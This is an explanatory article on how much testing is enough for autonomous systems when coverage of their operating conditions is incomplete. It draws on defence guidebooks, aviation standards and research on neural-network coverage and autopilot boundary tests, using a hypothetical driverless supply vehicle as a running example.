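# How much testing is enough for an autonomous system when coverage is incomplete

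## Adequate tests, operational envelopes and coverage gaps

A test is adequate if it gives enough evidence for the decision that depends on it. Even for a new braking system or payroll program, someone has to judge whether a finite number of tests was enough. This is harder to judge for an autonomous system, which chooses its actions from what it senses, without a person deciding each one. Such a system meets more combinations of light, weather, traffic and faults than anyone can test. Someone must therefore decide whether to use it while some of its working conditions are still untested.

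Engineers have no single agreed definition of autonomy. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a working group of the engineering association IEEE, describes an autonomous system as one that decides how to achieve the goals a person gives it. The system is also expected to work with little human intervention in complex, unpredictable surroundings. The paper calls a robot in an assembly plant automated rather than autonomous. The robot may run without help, even intelligently, but the plant controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything it will do. Autonomy doesn't require high intelligence, so a simple machine that makes its own choices in a complex environment can qualify.

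Someone who tests an ordinary lorry can rely on a trained driver to deal with whatever the test left out. The important change for a tester is that an autonomous system has no operator to do this. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats the absence of a human from continuous control as a key challenge, and notes that it moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

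### A driverless supply vehicle

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a driverless vehicle carries supplies on a fixed network of roads and tracks. Its planners have chosen six varying conditions (factors) and given each one three possible values (levels).

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, night |
| Precipitation | none, rain, snow |
| Surface | paved, gravel, mud |
| Other road users | none, vehicles only, vehicles and people on foot |
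| Satellite navigation | full signal, weak signal, no signal |
| Load | empty, half, full |

The target is at most 1 dangerous failure per 1,000 trips. A dangerous failure is an event that could injure someone, such as a collision or a slide off the track. The budget allows 1,000 live test trips, with the real vehicle on the real network.

The operational envelope is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the supply vehicle, it includes everything in the table, on this network, but not a public motorway. Automated-driving engineers call this the operational design domain. Leahy and colleagues quote a definition that mentions environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, along with traffic and road features that must be present or absent. They would like the idea extended to other autonomous systems, such as home robots, but note that roads are relatively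 structured and that homes vary in different ways.

People can make mistakes when they describe an envelope. Suppose the supply vehicle stops in thick dust, and the table has no entry for dust. The planners may never have meant the vehicle to drive in it, or they may have forgotten to include it even though dust is common on the network in summer. Leahy and colleagues ask for methods that can tell these cases apart, because a system outside its envelope calls for a different response from a system with a poorly described envelope.

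Coverage is the share of a declared set of conditions, or of combinations of conditions, that the tests exercised. If the declared light levels are day, dusk and night, and the testers drove only by day and at dusk, they covered two of the three. A coverage figure means little without the list of declared conditions, because testers could cover every condition on a list that omits dust and still know nothing about how the system performs in dust.

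### Coverage gaps and weak regions

A coverage gap is a part of the operational envelope that no test has covered. A weak region is a part where the system performs badly, whether or not anyone has tested it. Either can exist without the other, but they are easy to confuse because both can raise concern about the same conditions.

If no test trip took place at dusk, in rain, with a half load, the tests have a coverage gap. The vehicle may handle those conditions perfectly well, but there is no evidence either way. If the testers drove many trips on mud at night and the vehicle kept sliding off the track, those conditions are covered, and the testers know they are a weak region for the vehicle. The troublesome case is a gap that is also a weak region. For example, perhaps nobody drove in snow without a satellite signal, and the vehicle might lose the edge of the track there. The testers can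 tell from the log that those trips are missing, but not what would have happened on them.

Gaps and weak regions also need different remedies. More trips close a gap, but to deal with a weak region, engineers have to change the vehicle or keep it away from those conditions. Changing the vehicle can open new gaps, because the previous trips tested an older version.

The report of a 2019 US defence workshop compares the performance of an autonomous system to a Swiss cheese. The solid parts are conditions in which the system does well, and the holes are weak regions scattered through the inside. (This differs from the Swiss cheese model in safety engineering, in which each slice is a safeguard and an accident happens when the holes line up.) A test is like pushing a needle into the cheese at one point. A few needles will probably hit a large hole, but a great many can miss a small one.

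A tester who has measured an ordinary lorry's braking distance empty and full can reasonably estimate it half full, because braking distance grows with load. But an autonomous system that works under two sets of conditions may still fail under conditions between them. There is reason to expect this of systems that contain machine learning. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, contrasts hand-coded decision logic with logic that a model derives from patterns in its training data. According to the manual, such models often involve chance and commonly depend heavily on operating conditions, in ways that are difficult to anticipate. According to the department's 2025 guidebook, the performance of "black box" components, whose inner workings testers cannot follow, is unknown in untested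 scenarios.

The cheese analogy gives a reason not to assume that a coverage gap is harmless, but it doesn't show that every gap hides a failure. It isn't based on measurements of any particular system, and neither document gives a figure for how often an untested scenario turns out to be a weak region.

### Why complete coverage is out of reach

Practitioners gave up on eliminating coverage gaps some time ago. Test adequacy was the most widely recognised challenge at a 2015 US defence workshop on testing autonomous systems, and the workshop's 2016 report acknowledges that full coverage of a performance envelope may never be possible. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook still lists test adequacy and coverage among thirteen specific challenges.

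Testing every situation is difficult partly because each added factor multiplies the number of combinations. The supply vehicle has six factors with three levels each, which give 729 combinations, so a budget of 1,000 trips would let the testers try each one once. That would still leave gaps, because each level covers a range of conditions. "Rain" includes everything from drizzle to cloudburst, and a trip in drizzle is enough to count it as tested. If the planners add dust as a seventh factor with three levels, the count triples to 2,187, which exceeds the trip budget. The vehicle is also a modest case, since it runs on a fixed network and has a short list of factors. For autonomous systems in general, Leahy and colleagues conclude that the variety of situations rules out exhaustive testing as the main way to verify them.

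A list of combinations also leaves out the order of events, which can decide the outcome of a trip. If the satellite signal fails just before a junction, the vehicle may be unable to determine which branch it takes, but if the signal fails just after, it has already done so. Order matters because many autonomous systems, as Leahy and colleagues describe, build up an internal model of themselves and their surroundings from observations and use it to plan. Two trips can therefore reach the same place in the same light and weather with different models, and the vehicle may act differently. A tester who records only the conditions at that place would count the two trips as the same test.

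Other road users may also change their behavior in response to the vehicle. A pedestrian may step back when it slows, or may take the slowing as an invitation to cross. Drivers who notice that the vehicle always gives way may start to cut in front of it, in which case the vehicle has changed the traffic it was tested in. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, a research note from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, argues that for the purpose of dependability the environment might as well be an adversary. He lists ways to make a system misbehave: denying it information, feeding it misleading inputs, taking control of it without authority and threatening it with physical harm. An enemy can deny a system information by jamming a sensor, but a complex environment can also do so, for example when low sun shines into a camera. Tate concludes that nobody can test a system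 against all possible attacks, whether from an enemy or from the environment.

Finally, the system itself may change. Leahy and colleagues point out that a component that keeps learning in use may adjust its behaviour, which can weaken or invalidate its initial verification. They would like the system to detect such changes and alert its users, or even rerun some of its own tests, but they add that the part doing this checking would also need to be verified. Models can also vary before fielding. The 2024 Department of Defense manual warns testers that repeated training runs on the same inputs may produce different models. It asks for an independent test dataset that developers never receive, that includes examples unlike the training data, and that grows more comprehensive over time. This is a sensible way to handle a changing system, but it means the list of things to test is never finished.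 The manual leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature.

These difficulties are more severe for some systems than for others. A vehicle with frozen software on a closed track avoids most of the last two. But no amount of care can rule out a condition that nobody thought of. Leahy and colleagues treat such "unknown unknowns" as a separate challenge, because nobody can put into a model or a test plan an aspect of the world that they are unaware of.

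### Adequate for which decision, at what risk, accepted by whom?

If gaps always remain, asking whether the tests covered everything cannot distinguish a careful test programme from a careless one. Telling them apart requires asking which decision the tests are adequate for, at what level of risk, and who accepts that risk.

The decision matters because the same evidence can be plenty for one use and far too little for another. If nearly all the supply vehicle's test trips took place by day on paved roads and gravel, they might well support daytime runs on the same surfaces with a person on board who can brake. They would not support unattended night runs past people on foot. Tate bases his proposal, "evidence-based licensure", on this point. A certifying authority would license a system for use within limits that testing has identified, while evidence keeps accumulating through development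 and operation. He compares this to the licensing of cars and drivers. A car's certificate of roadworthiness does not cover off-road military operations, and a car licence does not entitle its holder to ride a motorcycle.

Tate's more ambitious hope is to have confidence in a system in situations that nobody has tested. In his example, a vehicle hits a tree. It may have failed to see the tree, recognise it as a tree, or register that trees are impassable. It may also have planned a bad path, or hit the tree on purpose to avoid something worse. Instruments that could tell these causes apart would show whether the system acts for the right reasons, and a system that does so consistently should also behave well in untested situations. If this worked, it would be the best available answer to coverage gaps. But testers would need to follow the system's internal processing, which black-box components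 make difficult, and Tate argues for the approach without reporting a trial of it.

A statement of risk has to specify the conditions it applies to. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement for fewer than one accident per million hours of driving, in daylight, on major highways. They also point out that confirming such a rate through real driving would mean running unverified vehicles for a long time. The supply vehicle's target of 1 dangerous failure per 1,000 trips is far less strict, but it raises the same problem on a smaller scale. In the 2024 manual, the Department of Defense tells its test organisations to use risk assessments to inform the test scope, meaning which conditions they test, how often and how realistically. An adequacy criterion is a stated rule for deciding whether the results are enough. An example is "Ten night trips on every surface, with no dangerous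 failure", though this is not necessarily a good criterion.

Whatever the rule, some risk remains after testing and safeguards, and this is called residual risk. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by someone with the authority to make it, to operate despite a known residual risk. For example, the head of logistics might sign a statement that the supply vehicle may run in snow, where testers completed only a handful of trips, because the outposts need fuel in winter. If the vehicle ran in snow only because nobody had noticed the lack of snow trips, that would not be risk acceptance, since nobody knew about the risk.

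Testers set out the evidence and its gaps, but someone else makes that decision. For major defence programmes, US law also requires a report on whether the operational test was adequate. The person who signs relies heavily on this account. The list of gaps may be the only warning the head of logistics gets about a driverless vehicle, because there is no human driver to notice that conditions have turned bad and pull over.

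## Which adequacy standards for conventional systems carry over

Engineers have established ways to decide when they have tested a conventional system enough. They check how much of the program ran during testing, spread test points across the conditions according to a plan, or test the hardest cases and infer that easier ones will work. They also rely on a trained operator to handle surprises, and on a product that doesn't change after the test. Each practice depends on an assumption about the system that may not hold for advanced autonomy.

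Ordinary testing works for simple autonomous functions that compare a few sensor readings with thresholds. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), gives the examples of anti-lock brakes, smart cruise control and hands-free parking. Ordinary testing works less well as engineers add sensors and let the software control more of the car's actions.

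### Code coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code ran during the tests. Suppose the supply vehicle's software contains a hand-written rule to brake if the vehicle is moving and either the laser sensor or the camera detects an obstacle. If A means the laser detects an obstacle, B means the camera does and C means the vehicle is moving, the vehicle brakes when "(A or B) and C" is true.

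Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. One test in which the vehicle brakes is enough for this rule. Branch coverage requires every decision to be both true and false at least once, so the testers must add a test in which the vehicle doesn't brake. These two tests can meet both standards without the camera ever detecting anything, so both could still pass if the programmer forgot the camera and wrote "A and C".

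Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) would expose that mistake. For each condition, it requires a pair of tests in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it, and four tests are enough to do this here.

| Test | A: laser detects obstacle | B: camera detects obstacle | C: vehicle moving | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | brake |
| 2 | no | no | yes | don't brake |
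| 3 | no | yes | yes | brake |
| 4 | yes | no | no | don't brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 2 and 3 only in B, and tests 1 and 4 only in C. A program without the camera condition fails test 3. Trying every combination would take only eight tests here, but a decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations. MC/DC may need as few as eleven tests for that decision.

Aviation authorities accept the standard DO-178C as a basis for certifying airborne software. It calls for MC/DC where a software failure could be catastrophic, decision coverage (much the same as branch coverage) one level of severity lower, and statement coverage one level below that. Testers derive the tests from the software's requirements, then measure which code the tests reached. Unreached code may mean that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code isn't needed. In the talk *How Can We Provide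 Assured Autonomy?*, Kuhn (2024) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology puts testing and verification at 88% of the cost of life-critical aviation software, compared with about 50% for consumer software.

The money is well spent if the program's behaviour depends on its branches. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on stored numbers called weights. For each layer of the network, the program multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output to the next layer. It runs the same code for a picture of an empty track as for a picture of a child on the track. Even if the simple function contains a branch, for example to replace negative numbers with zero, a single picture will normally cause both sides of the branch to run.

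One picture can therefore give full code coverage and reveal almost nothing about what the network recognises. Replacing all the weights with random numbers would make the network useless, but coverage would still be 100%. Kuhn concludes that MC/DC doesn't fit neural networks, because the code stays the same while the weights vary. Testers of the supply vehicle should still use MC/DC for the hand-written braking rule. But those four tests treat the camera system's output as a fixed input, so they can't show whether the system detects a child at dusk.

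### Neuron coverage and what came after it

In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues tried to adapt structural coverage to neural networks by counting neurons, the units that make up a network, instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. They showed that a handful of random inputs could run all the code but leave most neurons inactive, so neuron coverage at least distinguished a small test set from a large one.

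The testing tool DeepXplore altered inputs to activate more neurons and to make networks trained for the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors, some of them in networks that steer cars. These results showed that the tool was useful, but they didn't establish that a test set with high neuron coverage is adequate. Much of the tool's success may have come from the search for disagreements.

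*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) reports that, in test sets generated to raise neuron coverage, higher coverage was associated with fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a bias towards particular outputs. A tester who aimed for higher coverage could therefore end up with a worse test. Neuron coverage can still describe what happened inside a network, but these results give little reason to use it as an adequacy criterion.

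Kuhn recommends that testers measure the inputs directly by establishing which combinations of conditions their tests included (combinatorial coverage), then check whether the system handles them. In *Assured Autonomy*, a talk for a workshop of the US nuclear regulator, Kuhn adds that adequacy measures must consider sequences of inputs. Aviation guidance has moved in a similar direction. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to define the operational design domain and show that their data represent it. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began joint work in 2019 on a standard for machine learning in aviation. DO-178C has no equivalent of MC/DC for a trained network.

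### Designed experiments

In a designed experiment, testers vary several factors according to a plan and use the results to estimate what would happen in combinations they didn't try. Suppose they want the supply vehicle's average braking distance in all 729 combinations of conditions. If each factor adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, they need to estimate only 13 numbers: a baseline and two adjustments for each of the six factors. For the surface, the adjustments would be the extra distances on gravel and on mud. Thirteen well-chosen combinations are enough to estimate these numbers, though the testers would repeat some trips to average out chance variation.

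The saving shrinks if factors interact, for example, if a full load adds more to the braking distance on mud than on a paved road. Allowing for interactions between every pair of factors takes 4 more numbers for each of the 15 pairs, which raises the total from 13 to 73. If any number of factors can interact in any way, the total is 729 and the testers have saved nothing.

Engineers can often rule out most interactions because they understand the physics. If the response is smooth, they can also interpolate between tested levels, for example by inferring how a half-full lorry behaves from tests with it empty and full. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, Bieber and colleagues, 2020), an IDA proposal for testing military systems, gives the example of an aircraft: testers fly it near the edges of its flight envelope and use aerodynamics to infer that it is safe in between. Some evidence from conventional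 software suggests that few factors matter at once. Kuhn reports that in 15 years of recall data on medical devices, a single factor caused 65% of software faults, and one or two factors caused 96%. This pattern may not hold for systems that learn their behaviour from data, which those devices did not.

Learned behaviour can violate the assumption of a smooth response. According to Sparrow and colleagues, the possible situations are too complex, and the system's responses too nonlinear, for designed experiments to guarantee adequate coverage. Random sampling doesn't solve the coverage problem either, because nobody is likely to know how often each combination of inputs, mission and internal state will occur.

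A less obvious problem is that testers may vary the wrong factors. Porter and colleagues describe an autonomous car trained where the edge of the road usually coincides with a rise in the ground, such as a kerb or a bank. The car may learn to detect the rise instead of the edge. It would then pass every test on such roads but drive off a cliff, where the ground falls away. The car would be making decisions in the same way as before, but the testers would have been wrong about what it was detecting.

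An analyst can't tell from ordinary statistics whether a car relies on the wrong cue, such as a kerb, to detect the edge of the road. After hundreds of trips on roads with kerbs, the analyst could calculate a small margin of error for how often the car detects the edge, but that margin allows only for chance variation between trips. More trips on the same roads would shrink the margin without making the car any safer on a cliff road that has no kerb.

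Participants in a US defence workshop on autonomous systems thought that designed experiments remain valuable but may not suffice. That seems right, as the supply vehicle illustrates. A designed experiment is a good way to measure how far the vehicle travels once the brakes are on. But until testers know which information the vehicle's decision to brake depends on, they can't extend results about that decision to new conditions. Porter and colleagues want to obtain that knowledge first, so that testers can keep using their existing statistical methods.

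### Worst-case and boundary tests

Engineers test a system at its limits and treat success there as evidence that it will work in easier conditions. For example, a bridge that holds a 40-tonne lorry will also hold a 20-tonne one. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that this reasoning requires a property they call rationality, which means that an autopilot that passes a difficult test also passes easier versions of it.

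To test for rationality, they needed a reliable way to tell which of two cases is easier. They used situations where the autopilot must give way to an approaching vehicle and there may be a stationary vehicle beyond the crossing point. Suppose the supply vehicle needs 4 seconds to reach a junction, and a lorry is approaching it at 15 metres per second. The supply vehicle can go first only if the lorry is at least 60 metres away. It also needs enough room to stop behind anything standing on the far side. Moving the lorry or the stationary vehicle further away cannot make the case harder, because any manoeuvre that was safe before remains safe. If the supply vehicle crosses safely with the lorry at 65 metres, it should also do so with the lorry at 80 metres.

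Li and colleagues ran such cases in simulation on eight openly available autopilots, which had to merge, change lanes, and cross junctions with yield signs or traffic lights. Four were modular, with separate components for separate functions, and four were end-to-end AI systems. Five of the eight passed a harder case and then had a safety failure in an easier one. All four AI systems did this in one or two of the driving situations, in 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases. Apollo was the only modular system that did it, in 3.9% of lane-change cases. It also waited unnecessarily in 12.7% of merging cases.

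Other vehicles could change an autopilot's decision even when they should have made no difference. LMDrive merged successfully ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point. When the researchers added a second vehicle behind the first, at 45 metres, LMDrive waited for both to pass.

The percentages apply only to the cases the researchers chose and don't measure how often such failures would happen in traffic. Three modular autopilots showed no irrational behaviour, although one, Autoware, didn't move in the lane-change tests. Still, a few counterexamples are enough to show that testers can't assume an autopilot will behave rationally.

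The experiments also give a good reason to keep testing at the limits. The most common failures occurred near the boundary between waiting and going, where an autopilot often overestimated its ability to cross in time. The AI system Transfuser failed this way in 71.5% of cases at junctions with yield signs. Difficult tests therefore find many failures, but a system that passes them still needs the easier tests.

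#### When one manoeuvre covers its own middle

Testers often assume that a successful manoeuvre also covers every moment within it. If a vehicle brakes safely from 30 metres per second, it passes through 27.5 metres per second, so they see no need for a separate test from that speed. This is correct if the vehicle always brakes at the same rate. At 5 metres per second squared, it needs 90 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. It travels about 14 metres while slowing to 27.5 metres per second and another 76 before stopping, which is the same distance it would need if it had started at 27.5 metres per second.

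Li and colleagues call this consistency "determinacy". An autopilot may choose between manoeuvres, but it must carry out the chosen manoeuvre the same way from any point along it. Seven of the eight autopilots failed this requirement for braking. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop when it started at 27.5 metres per second than when it had slowed to that speed from 30. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres.

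All eight autopilots failed the requirement for acceleration. In one test, the Carla autopilot accelerated across a junction ahead of an approaching vehicle and stopped safely on the other side. In a second test, which started partway through that successful run with the same speeds and distances, Carla accelerated less and collided with the approaching vehicle. A long, successful trip may therefore cover much less than one would assume from its log, because the vehicle might behave differently if it started from any of the recorded moments.

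#### Failures that don't count and passes that don't help

Li and colleagues also warn against tests that no vehicle could pass. If another car runs a stop sign and leaves no time to brake, the collision is poor evidence against the autopilot. They cite a manual analysis in which 151 of 192 simulated accidents generated by a tool called AV-Fuzzer were attributed to the other vehicles. Accident counts can also include repeats. Another tool produced 52 accidents, but only 4 were distinct, and the rest differed only in objects irrelevant to the autopilot's decision.

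Easy tests cause the opposite problem. Suppose two vehicles approach a merge point at the same constant speed, and a collision is possible only if both are within 5 metres of that point at the same time. If their distances from it differ by more than 10 metres, they can't collide, however poor the autopilot is. Li and colleagues therefore want each test to require a reaction, so that the vehicle would fail if it kept its original speed.

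They propose designing autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start, so that a small set of difficult tests could cover many easier ones. They admit that it's hard to imagine how to guarantee rationality in an end-to-end AI system. They also conclude that strong guarantees are impossible with current methods, a stronger claim than their experiments on eight open autopilots in four traffic situations can support. The experiments do support a more modest rule, that testers who want to rely on worst-case results should first check for irrational behaviour and should keep some easy and intermediate cases in the test.

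### The operator and the fixed configuration

In *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) note that testers have relied on operators' training and common sense for many kinds of safety, both in the field and on the test range. The supply vehicle will slow down in thick dust only if its design makes it, and testers have to check that it does.

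The lack of a driver also affects how engineers rate hazards. Automotive safety analysts rate a hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how likely the driver is to prevent the harm, which is called controllability. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, ask what controllability to assign to a fully autonomous vehicle. The cautious answer is none, and hazards that once seemed minor because a driver could easily avoid them would then need much stronger evidence.

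Human drivers also differ from one another, so twenty of them are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same morning. Twenty driverless lorries might, because they run the same software. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same ways, possibly at the same time. Poor performance in snow that would be a nuisance in one vehicle could stop all deliveries when snow falls across the network.

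When engineers change conventional software, they can usually trace which functions the change affects and repeat the relevant tests. Retraining a neural network can alter weights throughout it, so engineers may not be able to trace the effects in this way. Haugh and colleagues add that a system that keeps learning in use needs periodic regression testing, in which testers repeat earlier tests to look for new faults, and predictions of how the learning might change it. Any change to software may also invalidate mathematical proofs about it, so engineers need to prove the properties again.

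Freezing the software avoids much of this trouble, but as Koopman and Wagner point out, tests of algorithms that involve chance can't be repeated exactly. One successful trip through mud is therefore weaker evidence than one successful run of a conventional program, which gives the same output for the same input every time.

### How to spot the systems that need different tests

Asking whether a product contains AI is a poor way to find the systems for which standard tests give misleading results. Porter and colleagues report that the US military's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes to declare whether they involved AI. None responded, although the centre had itself counted several hundred programmes that involved AI. Budgets or politics may have played a part, but programmes also disagree about what "AI" means.

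Porter and colleagues suggest breaking a mission into tasks and asking which decisions the system makes in each one. They distinguish three types:

- Executive decisions set goals or limits. The supply vehicle might decide to deliver to the northern outpost first.
- Perceptual decisions interpret the situation. The vehicle might decide that a dark patch ahead is a puddle.
- Procedural decisions select the next action, such as steering left.

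Testers already know how to test most procedural decisions. For example, they can judge an aircraft's autopilot by whether it holds the chosen speed and altitude. The exception is a system that solves a large, complicated task entirely through moment-to-moment actions, with no intermediate goals to test separately. Testers would have to explore that task about as extensively as the training did. For perceptual and executive decisions, the usual measures of success may not be enough. The types of decision can't be ranked by danger, since mistaking a person for a shadow can do as much harm as choosing a bad goal.

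Testers also need to ask whether they understand what drives each decision. Porter and colleagues compare a pressure-triggered landmine with a sentinel robot that shoots enemies who come too close. Both select targets without an operator. Testers know that the mine responds to weight and can't tell a soldier from a civilian, so they can predict what it will do without an elaborate experiment. They may not know the robot's criteria, and good results in a few tests wouldn't reveal them. Standard tests are most likely to mislead when a system makes an important decision for reasons the testers can't identify.

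The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) also recommends identifying systems by the characteristics that make them difficult to develop, test and maintain. This keeps the special process from applying to well-understood older systems that a broad definition of AI might include.

### A model of how the system decides

For systems that testers don't understand, Porter and colleagues propose obtaining a decision model, which describes what information drives the system's choices and how. The model doesn't have to be accurate in every detail, but it has to predict what the system will do in untested conditions.

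If a system follows explicit rules, testers can get much of the model from its design, but for a black box they have to infer it from data. They might change parts of an image to find out which ones influence a network's output. Many systems combine both approaches. One network may detect edges and another may assemble them into shapes, so testers know what passes between the networks without knowing how each one works inside. They can test each network separately with artificial inputs, then test longer and longer chains, because an error in one part can grow as it passes through the others.

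Even a rough model can save a lot of testing. Porter and colleagues imagine an autonomous car that finds the edge of the road by its painted lines, and so will fail on dirt and gravel. Much of the supply vehicle's network has no painted lines, so if the vehicle worked that way, its engineers could reject the design before running any of the 1,000 trips.

A plausible model of how a system works still needs testing. Suppose the supply vehicle seems to find the edge of the track by the contrast between gravel and grass. It should then struggle when snow covers both. If it drives well in snow, the testers' model is wrong, and other predictions based on it may be wrong too. Porter and colleagues therefore advise testers to look for unpredictable behaviour, including unexpectedly good behaviour. Operators can plan around a predictable weakness, for example by keeping the vehicle at the depot when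 it snows.

The hard part is obtaining a model of a fully autonomous black box. Recorded data are not enough, because a vehicle that can't identify an object may move to get a better view, and a recording can't respond to that. A simulator can, but testers need to know which features of the world it must reproduce, and those are the features they hope to discover. Live tests avoid this problem but cost more and are more dangerous. Manufacturers can also obstruct testing. Porter and colleagues had met programmes that refused to explain their decision software to testers or let them install measuring equipment.

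The proposal is a roadmap, and its authors acknowledged in 2020 that inferring models from data took a great deal of labour and had mixed success. Like Tate's idea of checking whether a system acts for the right reasons, it works best on systems that are already fairly easy to understand. Porter and colleagues reply that the alternatives are to test everything, which is practically impossible, or to accept an unknown amount of risk. Tate's licensing proposal is a middle course that would limit use to conditions that testing supports, which is less ambitious but requires much less of the model.

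The table sets out how each conventional practice fares with advanced autonomy.

| Conventional practice | What it assumes | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold tests of simple functions, such as anti-lock brakes | A few known inputs determine the result | Yes |
| Code coverage of hand-written software | The program's branches determine its behaviour | Yes, for those parts of the system |
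| Designed experiments | The tested factors drive the result, and responses are smooth or interactions few | With changes: testers must check which information drives decisions |
| Worst-case and boundary tests | A system that passes a hard case will pass easier ones | With changes: testers must also sample easier cases |
| Reuse of old test results | The system stays the same | With changes: frozen software preserves them better than software that learns or receives updates |
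| Code coverage of a neural network | Running the code exercises its behaviour | No |
| Neuron coverage as an adequacy criterion | Activating more neurons makes a better test | No |
| Treating one successful manoeuvre as a test of every state within it | The system behaves consistently from each of those states | No, unless testers have shown this consistency |
| Reliance on an operator in untested conditions | A trained person can notice trouble and intervene | No, if the system runs unattended |

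## Describing the operational envelope and measuring coverage

To measure coverage, testers first need a list of the conditions the system is meant to handle. They name the factors, divide each one into levels, remove combinations that can't occur, and estimate how often the others occur in use. Then they calculate how much of the list the tests covered. Software can do this calculation, but the earlier steps depend on judgement, and a mistake in any of them can go unnoticed even when the coverage score is perfect.

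### Listing the factors

Planners can start from an existing taxonomy. The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) and its British forerunner, PAS 1883 (2020), sort the conditions for automated driving into scenery (such as road type and surface), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (mainly other road users). Each group has more specific entries. Environmental conditions include airborne particles, so checking the taxonomy could have led the supply vehicle's planners to include dust. It would help less with the load, which is a property of the vehicle rather than its surroundings.

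A taxonomy sorts conditions into categories, while an ontology also describes how things relate to each other. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses ontologies to describe the surroundings of an automated train. A stretch of track consists of three to seven sections, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. Each signal has a type, a state and a position relative to the track. An ontology takes more work than a table of factors, but it can describe a scene with three people in different places. The supply vehicle's table records only that there are people on foot.

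### Choosing levels and removing impossible combinations

A level is useful if the system performs about equally well throughout it. Wiesbrock says testers should keep splitting a class of conditions until the failure rate is probably the same everywhere within it. He concedes that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the classes as fine as possible.

The choice of levels affects the coverage score. Suppose the supply vehicle's testers have covered every pair of levels, but all their rain trips were in drizzle. If they then split "rain" into "drizzle" and "cloudburst", the number of possible pairs rises from 135 to 150, because a cloudburst can coincide with any of the 15 levels of the other five factors. Coverage of pairs falls from 100% to 90%, although the tests are the same. Two coverage scores are therefore comparable only if they use the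 same levels. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an earlier criticism that the usual methods of choosing levels and combinations don't provide a systematic way to determine meaningful coverage.

Testers also remove combinations that can't happen, since otherwise they could never reach 100% coverage. If the vehicle physically couldn't enter mud with a full load, 81 of the 729 full combinations would be removed, leaving 648. A rule against driving on mud with a full load isn't enough reason to remove the combination, because someone may load the vehicle wrongly or rain may soften the track during the trip. The supply vehicle's planners found no impossible combinations, so they kept all 729.

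### Attaching frequencies of use

A plain list gives a snowy night without a satellite signal the same importance as a dry day on a paved road. Planners distinguish them by exposure, the share of real use that falls in each part of the envelope. They can estimate it from route plans, weather records and the logs of human-driven lorries that make the same deliveries.

It would be hard to estimate 729 exposures one by one. Estimating each factor separately and multiplying is easier, but it can give the wrong answer when one factor affects another, as rain does by causing mud. Suppose it rains on 20% of trips, 10% of trips are on mud, and half of the muddy trips take place in rain. Then 5% of trips have both rain and mud, but multiplying 20% by 10% gives 2%.

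Wiesbrock proposes a way to include such dependencies without listing every combination. Planners specify how often each level of a factor occurs overall, then describe in simple terms how the factors affect each other, for example that high-speed railway lines tend to have longer and gentler curves. An algorithm calculates probabilities for the combinations that fit both the frequencies and the descriptions. It stores them as a Bayesian network, in which the probabilities for one factor depend on the values of others. The operational design domain then gives the probability of each combination of conditions as well as listing the conditions.

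Testers can then draw test cases at random from the distribution, so common combinations come up more often than rare ones. The software makes each abstract case concrete by picking a value within each level. For a "fast" train, defined as 50 to 150 km/h, it might pick 87 km/h.

Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on a simplified railway, and for the moving vehicles he ignores all dependencies, such as drivers slowing down near a level crossing. He reports that in earlier experiments, choosing tests by even rough frequencies worked much better than choosing them by combination alone. He has yet to try the new method in depth on a concrete AI test and compare it with conventional methods.

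### Calculating combinatorial coverage

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *t*-way combinatorial coverage as the fraction of possible combinations of levels, across every set of *t* factors, that appear in the data. Testers choose the value of *t*.

The nine trips below cover every pair of levels for three of the supply vehicle's factors. Each cell shows the surface for one trip.

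| | No precipitation | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | paved | gravel | mud |
| Dusk | gravel | mud | paved |
| Night | mud | paved | gravel |

Every surface appears once in each row and once in each column, so the plan pairs every surface with every light level and with every kind of precipitation. It covers 100% of pairs but only 33% of triples, because it contains 9 of the 27 combinations of all three factors. For example, no trip takes place on mud in daytime rain.

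There are 15 ways to choose two of the vehicle's six factors, and each choice allows nine pairs of levels, which makes 135 pairs. There are 20 ways to choose three factors, with 27 combinations each, which makes 540 triples. If conditions don't change during a trip, the trip covers 15 pairs and 20 triples.

Nine trips would cover all 135 pairs if no pair were repeated, but with six factors some repetition is unavoidable. A plan that covers every *t*-way combination at least once is called a covering array. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists the smallest arrays, and the one that covers every pair for the supply vehicle has 12 trips.

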